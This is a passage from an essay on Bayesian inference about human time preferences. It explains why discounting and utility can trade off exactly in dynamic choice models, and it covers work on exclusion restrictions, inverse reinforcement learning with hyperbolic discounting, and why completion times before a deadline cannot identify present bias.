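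Suppose the modeller is more cautious about tastes and lets V range from 0 to 200. Discounting still explains the behaviour only if V is between 13.3 and 20, but that range now holds only a thirtieth of the prior. The marginal likelihood of discounting falls to 0.033, while that of slips remains 0.0475. The Bayes factor therefore drops from 7.0 to 0.70, which slightly favours slips. On Kass and Raftery's scale, 7.0 is positive evidence for discounting, while 0.70 is evidence for slips too weak to be worth more than a bare mention. The woman's behaviour and the discounting model's best fit to it are the same in both calculations.

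Ignorance is another possible explanation. A woman who does not discount and does not know about the doughnut shop will head for the café and, if V is below 10, will change her mind when she sees the shop. The probability that V is below 10 is 1/2 under the narrow prior and 1/20 under the wide one.

| Explanation | Values of V that fit | Marginal likelihood, V from 0 to 20 | Marginal likelihood, V from 0 to 200 |
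|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting with k = 1 | 13.3 to 20 | 0.333 | 0.033 |
| Slips on 5% of choices | any | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Unaware of the doughnut shop | below 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

If the observer starts with equal probabilities for the three explanations, the narrow prior on V gives 38% for discounting, 5% for slips and 57% for ignorance. The wide prior gives 25%, 36% and 38%. Ignorance beats discounting by a factor of 1.5 in both cases, because widening the prior on V lowers their likelihoods by the same proportion. That factor is small enough for the prior on ignorance to decide between them. An observer who thinks the woman is ten times as likely to be a discounter as to have missed the shop will still favour discounting by nearly seven to one. An observer who knows that she moved to the area yesterday may reasonably favour ignorance.

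MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam’s Razor*, calls the penalty for a wide prior an Occam factor. In the simplest case, it is the width of the parameter range that still fits the data divided by the width that the prior allowed. For the discounter, it is 6.7/20 with the narrow prior and 6.7/200 with the wide one. The factor penalises explanations that need finely tuned parameters, such as time inconsistency in the restaurant study by Evans and colleagues.

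The penalty is justified because an explanation that could have fit almost anything deserves less credit for fitting what happened. MacKay gives the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which fits both the rule "add 4" and a cubic formula with carefully chosen fractions. If the two kinds of rule have equal prior probabilities, and the numbers in them have plausible ranges, the simple rule comes out about forty million times more probable. MacKay concedes that the figure depends on those ranges. Making one of them ten times wider would still leave a factor of millions, whereas the same change reverses the result in the doughnut example.

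A modeller can also create the penalty by accident. Kass and Raftery describe Bartlett's paradox, in which giving a parameter a very wide prior to be "noninformative" forces the Bayes factor to favour the explanation that does not use the parameter. Here that explanation is slips, because their fit does not depend on V. Slips become more probable than discounting when the upper limit on V passes about 140, and at a limit of 2,000 they are favoured by fourteen to one.

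This reversal depends on how the modeller represents slips. Under the softmax rule, slips become rare as V moves away from 10, so a noisy non-discounter also needs V to lie in a band, here around 10. With α = 1, the marginal likelihood of this explanation is 0.05 under the narrow prior and 0.005 under the wide one. The Bayes factor for discounting is then 6.7 under both priors.

Further observations can also outweigh the penalty. If the woman makes the same reversal on a second day, the discounter was certain to do so, whereas the slipping agent again had a probability of only 0.0475. The Bayes factor for discounting over slips rises to 148 with the narrow prior and 15 with the wide one. The two Bayes factors will always differ tenfold, but both now support discounting.

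### Flat priors and what they assume

Even a uniform prior, like the one behind the 0.59 in the restaurant study, can favour one explanation over another, because the modeller has to choose its interval. For the woman who always takes the doughnut, raising the upper limit on k from 0.2 to 4 increases the probability that she prefers the café from 9% to 47%. Also raising the upper limit on V from 20 to 200 increases it to 67%.

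Whether a bound matters depends on the observation and the question. With k limited to 1, the probability that she prefers the café is 33% whether V runs to 20 or to 200, because her choices already rule out every value above 20. But the same change in the range of V moved the Bayes factor for discounting over slips from 7.0 to 0.70. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, argue more generally that nobody can judge how strong a prior is without knowing the data model that goes with it. They also note that the prior should logically come before the data model, but modellers often choose it with a particular likelihood in mind.

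Whether a prior is flat also depends on the scale used for the parameter. Discount parameters can plausibly differ by factors of ten or more, so a modeller might prefer a prior that is uniform in log k. Over the interval from 0.01 to 1, that prior gives half its probability to values below 0.1, while a prior uniform in k gives them only 9%.

If k cannot exceed 1 and the prior on V is uniform from 0 to at least 20, the probability that the woman who always takes the doughnut prefers the café is m/(1 + m), where m is the prior average of k. The prior uniform in k has an average of 0.505, which gives 34%, and the prior uniform in log k has an average of 0.215, which gives 18%. The prior uniform in log k needs a lower bound on k above zero, because the range of log k would otherwise be infinite. Moving that bound from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the probability from 18% to 10%, even though an agent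 with k = 0.01 behaves almost exactly like one who does not discount at all.

MacKay points out that the posterior's peak and average also change when the modeller switches to a nonlinear scale, so the most probable k and the most probable log k can describe different agents.

The restaurant study also assumed that tastes and discounting are independent. Giacomini and colleagues warn that independent priors can have unintended effects, because knowing that two parameters are unrelated is different from not knowing how they are related. They also warn that when the data narrow the parameters only to a set of values, a prior that seems uninformative can produce a spuriously informative posterior, even in large samples.

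### Priors that carry real knowledge

A Bayesian can accept all of these calculations without giving up the method. MacKay argues that "there is no such thing as inference or prediction without assumptions", and that using a prior at least makes them explicit. An observer who assumes that nobody discounts is making a much stronger assumption than one who puts a prior on k.

Priors can also be based on evidence. Kass and Raftery discuss an experiment on the bacterium *E. coli*, in which biologists tested whether a certain mutation was equally common in two groups of cells from one strain. The biologists also had data on twelve other strains, which showed how much such proportions usually differ, and a statistician could use those data to build the prior. In research on the size of the bowhead whale population, scientists accepted common prior distributions after long study and discussion.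 These priors can be wrong, but other people can examine the grounds for them.

Prior knowledge about people's biases can decide between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Shah and colleagues consider a graduate student who misjudges how long a paper will take. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier than she did, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. If the observer knows that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take, the first explanation becomes more plausible. Suppose that four students in five underestimate and the rest overestimate, and that the finishing date is equally probable under both explanations. The posterior odds are then 4 to 1, the same as the prior odds, so the conclusion rests on evidence from other students.

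The same argument could support the 9% figure for the woman at the doughnut counter. If earlier research on similar people and meals had found that k is nearly always below 0.2, an observer would have good reason to think she prefers the doughnut. An observer who picked 0.2 because it made a convenient grid would also get 9%, but would not have that reason to believe it.

Knowledge borrowed from earlier research still has to fit the case. People may discount money and doughnuts differently, and individuals may differ from even an accurate average. The problem is more serious when the earlier research relied on choices of the same kind. Suppose researchers watched a thousand diners choose between a doughnut now and a café meal one step away, and assumed that the meal was worth 12 to everyone. If a diner's discounted value for the meal was 8, they would have reported k = 0.5, but they would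 have reported k = 1 if they had assumed 16. A prior built on their results would carry that assumption into the next study, and adding more diners would not correct it. The researchers would need observations that separate discounting from taste to supply independent knowledge of k.

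## Discounting and utility can trade off exactly

Thousands of doughnut lunches narrowed the woman's taste and discounting only to the line V = 8(1 + k). Every lunch was the same choice between a doughnut now and a café meal one step away. An economist who follows people for years sees them choose in many situations, but even such varied data does not single out one point on the line without further assumptions, because a change in what people want can exactly offset a change in how much they discount.

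### What unlimited data would show

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. This definition leaves out sampling error. For sequences of choices, unlimited data means knowing exactly how likely people are to take each action in each state and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

Under the softmax rule with α = 1, choice probabilities reveal differences in value. Let Pₜ(a | s) be the probability of action a in state s at time t, and let r be a reference action, such as staying at home. Then

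ln[ Pₜ(a | s) / Pₜ(r | s) ] = Wₜ(s, a) − Wₜ(s, r)

where W is the total value of an action to the person at the moment she chooses. But W combines the immediate utility of the action with the discounted value of everything that follows, and the probabilities give only the sum.

Rust showed in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes* (1994) that this leaves the discount factor unidentified. Magnac and Thesmar showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) that the observer has to supply the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the utility of the reference action in every state. The choices then determine all the other utilities.

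Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in a problem with ten states and two actions: 200 beliefs about where actions lead, ten utilities and one discount factor. If people's beliefs are accurate, the observer can infer the 200 from the observed transitions. That leaves eleven unknowns, or twelve in a model with both β and δ. There are only ten independent choice probabilities to determine them, so discounting and utility can trade off exactly.

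Rawat and Rust also give a set of utilities that always fits, in which the utility of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Every state then has a long-run value of zero, so looking ahead makes no difference, and these utilities reproduce her behaviour perfectly at any discount factor. They almost certainly don't describe what she wants, but no choice she makes in the same environment will rule them out.

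### One set of tastes for every β and δ

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020; posted 2025) extends the result to present bias. The agents in its model are sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounters who face a fixed number of periods. They have accurate beliefs about where their actions lead, so their choices can reflect taste or discounting but not ignorance of the doughnut shop. The reference action has a utility of zero in every state. Under these assumptions, for any β and δ, exactly one utility function reproduces all the observed choice probabilities.

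The proof builds that utility function by working backwards from the last period, T. In that period there is no future to consider, so the choices reveal utility directly:

U_T(s, a) = ln[ P_T(a | s) / P_T(r | s) ]

We can also infer the long-run value of arriving in each state s from the person's choices. With softmax choice, this value, L_T(s), equals −ln P_T(r | s), which is large when the person rarely chooses the reference action r in that state.

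One period earlier, an action's value is its immediate utility plus βδ times the expected long-run value of the next state. The log-odds of the choices give the difference in total value, so the observer subtracts the part that comes from the future:

U_T₋₁(s, a) = ln[ P_T₋₁(a | s) / P_T₋₁(r | s) ] − βδ · { E[L_T | s, a] − E[L_T | s, r] }

Every term on the right is either observed, already calculated or chosen by the observer, so there is exactly one answer. The observer then calculates L for period T − 1, using the choices the agent will actually make and discounting later periods by δ alone, and moves back another period. The calculation always works because the utilities in each period are unrestricted, so they can take whatever values are needed to explain the choices under the chosen discounting. Abbring and colleagues prove the same result for an infinite horizon.

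Suppose a woman can telephone the café on Tuesday to book a table for Wednesday. On Wednesdays when she has a table, she eats at the café 88% of the time and otherwise eats a packed lunch. Without a table, she is equally likely to choose a sandwich bar or the packed lunch. The long-run values are −ln 0.12 = 2.12 with a table and −ln 0.5 = 0.69 without one, so a table is worth 1.43. On Tuesdays she books half the time, which means that the total value of booking is zero:

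U(booking) + βδ × 1.43 = 0

A woman who books on exactly half of all Tuesdays must lose about 1.3 units of utility from making the telephone call if her βδ is 0.9, but only 0.43 if it is 0.3. In the first case she would like someone else to make the call, while in the second she may need help to act on her interest in tomorrow's lunch.

As with the doughnut lunches, the choice between the two accounts depends on a prior, here the one for how unpleasant telephone calls are. Suppose that prior is a normal distribution centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it favours the account in which the woman is impatient by a factor of 19, because an unpleasantness of 1.3 would be unusual. With a standard deviation of 2, the factor is only 1.2.

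### Exclusion restrictions

To tell the two women apart, the observer needs something that changes the future benefit of booking without changing the telephone call. Suppose a booking secures a table only half the time on busy days. If the call is no more unpleasant on those days, any fall in bookings must reflect how much she cares about Wednesday. This assumption, which economists call an exclusion restriction, is that an action has the same immediate utility in two states that lead to different futures.

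If she books on 50% of ordinary Tuesdays and 36% of busy ones, the log-odds of booking fall by 0.575, while the expected benefit falls by half of 1.43, or 0.715. Dividing the first drop by the second gives a βδ of about 0.8, which implies that the disutility of the call is about 1.1 units.

The answer depends on the restriction being true. If the line is often engaged on busy days and getting through lowers utility by an extra 0.2 units, the future accounts for only 0.375 of the fall, and βδ is about 0.5. An observer cannot detect the mistake from these choices, because both versions fit them perfectly.

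Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, collect examples from applied work, including one from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. Late in the year, someone just below $2,510 pays the same for today's prescription as someone further below it, but faces higher prices sooner. If she cuts back before reaching that threshold, she is looking ahead. This inference relies on the drug being equally useful to both people, which would be wrong if those who have spent more are also sicker.

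Even a correct exclusion restriction may not identify a single discount factor. Abbring and Daljord construct a case of ordinary exponential discounting, with three states and two actions, in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices. A person may respond weakly to a change in her prospects because she cares little about the future, or because she cares a lot but the change makes little difference to her in the long run. The size of that difference depends on the discount factor, so the equation for the discount factor is nonlinear and can have several solutions.

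These results also depend on knowing the form of the random noise. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that, in a model with a parametric utility function, relaxing this assumption leaves a range of possible discount factors instead of a single one. With almost no restrictions on the noise, the range extends from 0 to 1.

### Separating β from δ in three periods

The observer can infer only the product βδ from the busy Tuesdays, because Wednesday is one period away and both parameters apply to it. A woman with β = 1 and δ = 0.8 would book just as often as one with β = 0.8 and δ = 1. To tell the two women apart, the observer needs to see an earlier choice with consequences further away.

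Abbring and colleagues show how this works with three periods. They take two states in which an action has the same immediate utility and compare how often people choose it in each. In period 2, only period 3 lies ahead, so

Δ₂ = βδ · G

Δ₂ is the difference in log-odds between the two states. G is the corresponding difference in how much the action adds to the expected value of period 3, and the observer can calculate it from the data. If G is not zero, the observer can solve this equation for βδ.

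A similar restriction in period 1 gives

Δ₁ = βδ · [ A + βδ·B + (1 − β)δ·C ]

A is the effect of the action on period 2. B is its effect on period 3 if the person takes the reference action in period 2, and C is its effect on period 3 if she makes her usual choices in period 2. All three can be calculated from the data. The last term appears because in period 1 the person gives period 3 more weight, relative to period 2, than she will give it once period 2 arrives. She foresees this and allows for it.

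βδ is already known and (1 − β)δ equals δ − βδ, so the only unknown is δ. If C is not zero, the equation has one solution, and dividing βδ by δ gives β. Theorem 1 then gives the one set of utilities that goes with this β and δ.

In the café example, suppose that in some weeks the café takes bookings for Wednesday only on Monday, and nothing she does on Tuesday matters. On Monday, she weights Wednesday's lunch by βδ². If βδ is 0.8, the weight is 0.64 for a woman with no present bias and 0.80 for one who discounts only through present bias. If both book on half of ordinary Mondays, the first will book on 39% of busy Mondays and the second on 36%.

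With more periods, the equations become polynomials of higher degree and can have more solutions. If the two restrictions apply in periods t₁ and t₂ of a problem with T periods, at most (T − t₁)(T − t₂) pairs of β and δ fit the data. For restrictions in periods 3 and 5 of a ten-period problem, that is at most 35 pairs, each with its own utilities. With an infinite horizon, the limit is the square of the number of states. Both limits come from Bézout's theorem on the number of points where two curves can meet, and they hold only if the two equations have no common factor. The actual number of solutions may be much smaller, or even zero. If it is zero, the model is inconsistent with the data, which could not happen without the exclusion restrictions.

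### Why the separate estimates are imprecise

The gap between 39% and 36% is small, considering that it separates a woman with no present bias from one whose discounting is all present bias. Even an observer who knew everything else exactly would need about 1,300 busy Mondays for the gap to reach two standard errors. Distinguishing a δ of 1 from a δ of 0.95, with βδ still at 0.8, would take about 21,000.

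Abbring and colleagues find the same difficulty in a simulation with three periods, six states and a million simulated people. The true values are β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50. When they use the exact choice probabilities, they recover both values to numerical precision, which confirms that the parameters are identified. They then draw 100 data sets with ordinary sampling error. The estimates spread along the curve β = 0.40/δ, so their product stays close to 0.40 while the separate values vary widely. That curve includes both a strongly present-biased person with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 and an unbiased but very impatient person with β = 1 and δ = 0.40. When they fit a model without present bias to data from the same simulated process, they estimate δ to be 0.40.

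The equation for period 1 shows the cause. When it is multiplied out, β and δ appear as βδ or β²δ² in every term but one, so raising β changes those terms as much as raising δ by the same proportion. The exception is a term in βδ², where raising δ has the larger effect. This term tends to vary with the others, so sampling error easily hides its separate contribution.

Abbring and colleagues also apply the method to household purchases of margarine. A rival brand's current price should not affect how much a household enjoys the brand it buys, but it helps predict future prices. This gives them 3,400 pairs of states to compare. They report that β and δ are again hard to separate, although the posted version omits the estimates because the purchase data are proprietary. An earlier analysis of the same data without present bias estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41, which would make a benefit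 four weeks away worth 3% of its immediate value. The low estimate may reflect shoppers' inattention to future margarine prices more than their impatience.

The researchers suggest looking for choices that show present bias more directly, such as preference reversals or a willingness to limit one's future options. Exclusion restrictions capture reversals only indirectly. If β is fixed at 1, one restriction determines δ, and a reversal shows up when that δ fails to satisfy the other restriction.

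### The mammography study

In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2015), Fang and Wang applied this kind of model to women's decisions about whether to get a mammogram. A mammogram brings discomfort and inconvenience now and a possible health benefit later. A woman who skips it may strongly dislike the procedure, or she may put too little weight on the future. Fang and Wang allowed for women who only partly foresee their own present bias, used exclusion restrictions to separate the explanations, and reported evidence of both present bias and naivety.

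They also offered a proof that such restrictions identify the model "generically", meaning in all but exceptional cases. Abbring and Daljord showed in a published comment that the proof's definition of "generic" does not exclude models that are identified nowhere. The main claim therefore has no implications for whether the mammography model is identified. Abbring and colleagues also describe the proof as incorrect and incomplete.

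This does not show that the mammography estimates are wrong. Abbring and colleagues think the model may be identified, but their theorem covers only sophisticated agents. If the woman is partly naive, the observer would also have to learn what she expects to do in future, which the data do not record. Abbring and colleagues mention a study of insecticide-treated bed nets by Mahajan and colleagues that does identify partial naivety in a three-period model, under a particular set of exclusion restrictions.

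### Tastes that stay the same over time

Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that β, δ and the utilities of a sophisticated agent can all be uniquely determined when the horizon is finite. The result depends on the assumption that utility does not change over time. In the theorem of Abbring and colleagues, each period has its own utilities, which can adjust to fit any discounting. They cannot adjust this way if, for example, a café meal is worth the same to a woman on every day of her stay in town. On her last day she has no later days to consider, so her choices reveal her tastes. If she chooses differently on an earlier day in the same state, the difference must come from the days she still has ahead. Data on how people behave as a deadline approaches have a similar structure.

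Tsubota's proof also works when the data stop before the last period, but it then relies on how choices change from one period to the next. With J states, it requires at least 3J − 1 periods of data, so ten states need 29 periods. The researcher must also know J − 1 pairs of actions or states with equal utility, and one utility level to set the scale. The usual practice of giving a reference action zero utility everywhere meets both requirements.

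Tsubota tests the method on simulated people who choose between two actions in each of 16 periods. The utility of one action is linear in a state variable with five values, and the utility of the other is zero. The table gives the average estimates from 1,000 simulated data sets, with standard errors in brackets.

| Parameter | True value | 2,000 people | 9,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, intercept | 0.5 | 0.503 (0.023) | 0.502 (0.011) |
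| Utility, slope | −0.2 | −0.203 (0.010) | −0.202 (0.005) |
| δ | 0.9 | 0.859 (0.208) | 0.863 (0.155) |
| β | 0.85 | 0.829 (0.211) | 0.835 (0.157) |

With 9,000 people, the utilities are accurate to within a few per cent, but a typical estimate of β could be 0.7 or 1 when the true value is 0.85. More than quadrupling the sample halves the errors in the utilities, as statistical theory predicts, but reduces the errors in β and δ by only a quarter. This is a good result for someone who wants to know what these people like rather than how biased they are, but it depends on the assumption that tastes are stable. If people valued the action less in earlier periods, the method would have to attribute some of that change to discounting.

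### When the discounting is already known

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, examine whether utilities can be identified when discounting is already known, so that the two can no longer offset each other. They assume that the observer knows the discount function, the amount of random noise, where every action leads, whether the agent is naive or sophisticated, and the probability of every action in every state. Only the rewards, their term for utilities, are unknown. Unlike Abbring and colleagues, they do not set the utility of any action to zero.

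The rewards remain ambiguous. Softmax choices depend only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state, so adding the same amount to all of those values leaves the choices unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that, whatever amount is picked for each state, some change to the rewards shifts the action values by exactly those amounts. They call this change naive or sophisticated potential shaping, depending on the agent, and show that two sets of rewards produce the same choices exactly when they differ by such a change.

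In their example, a woman can pay for a gym membership or go home, and once she is a member she can exercise or go home. The benefits of exercising come one step later. Joining has a utility of −1, exercising −16, the benefits 30 and going home 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so if she is naive, she tends to join. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she tends to go home. With α = 1, she joins 73% of the time and, after joining, exercises 27% of the time.

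A second woman, with different tastes, would do exactly the same. She likes joining for its own sake, finds exercise only slightly unpleasant and gets very little from it:

| | Woman who wants to be fit | Woman who likes joining |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1.5 |
| Later benefits | 30 | 1 |
| Exercise and benefits, without discounting | 14 | −0.5 |
| Chance of joining | 73% | 73% |
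| Chance of exercising once a member | 27% | 27% |

At the gym, the second woman values exercise at −1.5 + 1/2 = −1. She plans from the start to go home after joining, so joining is worth only its own utility of 1. The first woman gives up something she values when she goes home, while the second is right to go home. A friend who knows exactly how both women discount, and that both are naive, still cannot tell from their behaviour which of them to encourage to exercise.

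Skalse and Abate consider an observer who wants to work out what the agent would do if she discounted exponentially with some factor γ. They show that for any true rewards, there are others that produce the same observed behaviour but a different best course of action, unless γ equals the weight she gives to a reward one step away. In the gym that weight is 1/2, and at γ = 1/2 both women should go home. Once γ is above 16/30, the first should exercise and the second should not. The result holds in nearly any environment with a fixed limit on its length, and requires only that at least one state be more likely to follow some actions than others. If the observer also did not know how the agent plans, the range of possible rewards would be wider.

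The theorem of Abbring and colleagues gives a unique answer at this point only because it sets the utility of a reference action to zero in every state. In the gym example, enjoying the benefits is the only action available after exercising, so it would have to be the reference action there. With its utility set to zero, the same behaviour implies a utility of −1 for exercising and 1 for joining, and the observer would conclude that neither woman has any reason to exercise. Rawat and Rust warn that if this kind of normalisation is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly, but its predictions may fail when the environment changes.

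Observing the agent in a changed environment can also provide the missing information. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that rewards are identifiable up to a constant if the observer sees the same agent in two environments where actions lead to sufficiently different results. If the two women could choose between going home and getting the benefits of exercise immediately and without effort, the one who wants to be fit would almost always choose the benefits, while the one who likes joining would choose them 73% of the time.

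## Delay before a deadline as evidence of present bias

Wasserman and Frakes (2020), in *Procrastination in the Workplace*, found that US patent examiners complete nearly half of their first substantive reports immediately before the deadline, and attribute this to procrastination. A present-biased examiner puts a report off because the effort comes today and the reward comes later. But an examiner with no bias may also wait, in case tomorrow is more convenient. Economists call the benefit of keeping that possibility open the "option value of waiting".

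In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) ask whether completion times alone can separate these explanations. Tsubota recovered β and δ from behaviour near a final day by assuming stable tastes and a known distribution for the random influences on choice. Heidhues and Strack keep the first assumption but allow any distribution, and they prove that the timing then gives no information about β or δ. They also note that an earlier version of the patent study assumed the same effort cost every day. Under that assumption, people have no reason to wait for a better day, so present bias becomes the obvious explanation when people with ordinary discount rates work at the last minute.

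### Waiting for a cheaper day

In the model, a person has T days to complete a task once. Each day she draws a payoff independently from the same distribution F, which she knows but the observer does not. She sees today's payoff but not the later ones, and either completes the task or waits. If she misses the deadline, she suffers a penalty the next day.

For a parking fine, the payoff is mostly an effort cost x, such as the trouble of finding the ticket and filling in a form. Let Lₜ be the long-run expected cost of still having the ticket on day t, and let the L for the day after the deadline equal the penalty. A sophisticated agent pays the fine when the effort is below a cutoff cₜ:

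cₜ = βδ · Lₜ₊₁

Lₜ = F(cₜ) · E[x | x < cₜ] + (1 − F(cₜ)) · δ · Lₜ₊₁

A naive agent uses the same rule for today's cutoff, but she calculates Lₜ₊₁ as if her β will be 1 from tomorrow on.

Suppose a woman has three days to pay, the effort of paying is equally likely each day to be anything from 0 to 10, and the penalty for missing the deadline is 5. She has no present bias and does not discount. On the last day she pays if the effort is below 5, which has a 50% chance. Her expected loss on reaching that day is therefore 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.75, so on the second day she pays only if the effort is below 3.75, which has a 37.5% chance. The same calculation gives an expected loss of 3.05 on reaching the second day, so on the first day she has a 30.5% chance of paying.

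Her chance of paying rises as the deadline approaches because she has fewer days left that might be easy. Heidhues and Strack prove that the probability of completing the task on a given day, for someone who has not yet done so, never falls before the deadline. This holds for every β, δ and distribution F, whether the agent is naive, partly naive or sophisticated. A rise towards the deadline therefore can't count as evidence of present bias, since the model predicts it with or without the bias.

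### Thirty days to pay a parking fine

An observer might still hope to tell biased from unbiased people by the exact pattern of the rise. Heidhues and Strack compare two agents who each have 30 days to pay a parking fine and face a penalty of 5 if they don't. Neither discounts in the long run, so δ is 1. The first has no present bias, and her effort costs follow a log-normal distribution with a median of about 2.7. The second is sophisticated and has a β of 0.8. Her costs are also log-normal, but with a median of about 1.6 and more variation from day to day.

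If they still have the ticket on the last day, both agents pay it with a probability of about 73%. On each of the 30 days, their probabilities of paying differ by less than half a percentage point. The biased agent gives the penalty less weight, but paying usually takes her less effort, and these two differences almost cancel.

The formula for overturning prior odds gives the amount of data an observer would need to tell these two agents apart. At a completion probability of 73%, a gap of half a percentage point gives a KL divergence of about 0.000063 per decision. If the observer starts with odds of 10 to 1 against the true explanation, reaching even odds takes about ln(10)/0.000063 last-day decisions, which is more than 36,000. Only people who have waited 29 days supply such a decision. Pooling all 30 days reduces the number of people needed, because each person then contributes a decision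 every day until she pays.

This calculation also assumes that the observer knows both cost distributions exactly and only has to decide which agent produced the data. A real observer doesn't know how much trouble people have paying their fines.

### The shape of the distribution as a hidden prior

Researchers usually deal with this problem by assuming a standard shape for the distribution. In a second example, Heidhues and Strack test how much the choice of shape matters when the analyst knows almost everything else. The true agent has no present bias, does not discount, and must complete the task within five days. Her payoffs are uniform with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so they are benefits as often as costs.

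The analyst sees the exact completion probabilities, as if from unlimited data, and knows that δ is 1. The analyst also knows the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, but not that they are uniformly distributed. For each assumed shape of the payoff distribution, the table gives the β that best fits the agent's behaviour and the average log-likelihood per task for a naive agent.

| Assumed shape | Estimated β, naive | Estimated β, sophisticated | Log-likelihood per task |
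|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (true) | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.59186 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 | −1.59187 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 | −1.59188 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.63 | −1.59202 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 | −1.59627 |

All four wrong shapes lead the analyst to find present bias in someone who has none. An analyst who compares them and keeps the one with the highest likelihood concludes that the agent is naive with a β of 0.82.

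The error comes from the length of the distribution's tail. Uniform payoffs have an upper limit, whereas a normal distribution occasionally produces an exceptionally good day. An unbiased agent with normal payoffs would wait for such a day, so she would complete the task on the first day only 21% of the time, compared with 26% for the true agent. Because the task can bring an immediate benefit here, present bias makes people complete it sooner, so the analyst attributes the true agent's promptness to present bias. With β at 0.82, the normal model matches the true agent's probabilities to within about 0.3 percentage points on every day.

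An analyst would need more than 100,000 tasks to overturn odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the normal shape over the uniform one. Overturning the same odds would take about 14,000 tasks for the Laplace shape and about 520 for the extreme-value shape, which fits visibly worse.

Choosing a single shape for the payoff distribution gives every other shape a prior probability of zero, even if the analyst never writes down a prior. The upper limit on k in the doughnut example similarly rules out larger values of k, but that limit is a stated assumption about discounting. Switching from normal to Laplace payoffs lowers the estimate of β from 0.82 to 0.63, even though the choice looks like a technical detail.

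Suppose a Bayesian analyst gives the uniform and Laplace shapes equal prior probability. After 1,000 tasks, the uniform shape's expected log-likelihood is only 0.16 higher, a Bayes factor of 1.17. The analyst ends up about 54% confident in the uniform shape, with β near 1, and 46% confident in the Laplace shape, with β near 0.63. A colleague who began with odds of 3 to 1 for the Laplace shape would still give it a 72% probability.

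Watching people for longer does not reliably correct the estimates. When the true β is 1 and the agent has 30 or 60 days instead of five, the estimates move closer to 1, but even with 60 days they range from 0.79 to 0.90. Heidhues and Strack also examine a naive agent whose true β is 0.9. With five days, the estimates range from 0.73 for the normal shape to 0.47 for the extreme-value shape. As the number of days increases towards 60, the estimates eventually move further from 0.9.

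The error can also go the other way. When the true payoffs are logistic and the true β is 1, an analyst who assumes a Laplace shape estimates 0.96. One who assumes an extreme-value shape estimates 1.19, which would mean the agent gives the future too much weight.

### A distribution to fit any β and δ

Two theorems generalize these examples. The first covers any completion probabilities that lie strictly between 0 and 1 and never fall as the deadline approaches. For every β and δ above 0 and up to 1, and for every penalty, some distribution F makes a sophisticated agent complete the task with those probabilities. The second theorem gives the same result for fully naive agents, provided that δ is below 1 and missing the deadline carries a penalty. Completion times therefore cannot identify β, δ or whether the agent is naive. Even if δ is fixed in advance, every β still fits.

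The three-day example shows how to build such a distribution. The unbiased woman paid with probabilities of 30.5%, 37.5% and 50%. The table gives two other sets of effort costs, one for a woman with β = 0.8 and one for a woman with β = 0.5, both with δ = 1 and the same penalty of 5.

| Probability of drawing this cost | Effort if β = 0.8 | Effort if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30.5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
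| 12.5% | 3.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 |

With β = 0.8, the penalty feels like 4 on the last day, so the woman pays unless the effort is 6, which gives her a 50% chance of paying. Her expected cost on reaching the last day is 3.41, which feels like 2.73 the day before, so on the second day she pays if the effort is 1 or 2.4. On the first day her cutoff is 2.08, so she pays only if the effort is 1. Her probabilities match the unbiased woman's on all three days. The woman with β = 0.5 has cutoffs of 1.05, 1.49 and 2.5, which produce the same probabilities again. Both women would behave the same way if they were naive.

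To build the table, we put 30.5% of the probability below the first cutoff, 7% between the first and second cutoffs, 12.5% between the second and third, and the rest above the third. But moving the costs also moves the cutoffs. For sophisticated agents, Heidhues and Strack solve this problem by placing lumps of probability exactly at the cutoffs and finding their positions from a set of linear equations. This works because they assume that an indifferent agent waits. Some such rule is necessary because an agent who faced no costs would be indifferent every day and could follow any pattern.

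The proof for naive agents starts with a guess at the cutoffs and spreads the required probability evenly between neighbouring ones. The next step is to calculate which cutoffs an agent facing this distribution would use. Raising the guessed cutoffs improves the payoffs, which makes waiting more attractive and raises the calculated cutoffs. Tarski's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that the guessed and calculated cutoffs agree for at least one guess.

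If the penalty is unknown, or the task is compulsory, a fully patient and unbiased agent can fit the data with a payoff distribution of any mean and any variance above zero, so knowing typical payoffs does not help an analyst exclude the stranger distributions. Adding the same amount to every payoff and to the penalty leaves the agent's decisions unchanged, as does multiplying them all by the same positive number. Only finer features of the distribution, such as its skewness, could then provide evidence of present bias, and few researchers know how skewed the payoffs are for a task such as paying a parking fine.

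### Independent draws from one distribution

Heidhues and Strack prove that any β fits even when every day's draw comes from the same distribution, an assumption that helps the observer learn about β. Without that assumption, the result would be easy to show. The observer could suppose that the task is no burden on some days and a heavy burden on others, and set each day's chance of no burden equal to the observed completion probability.

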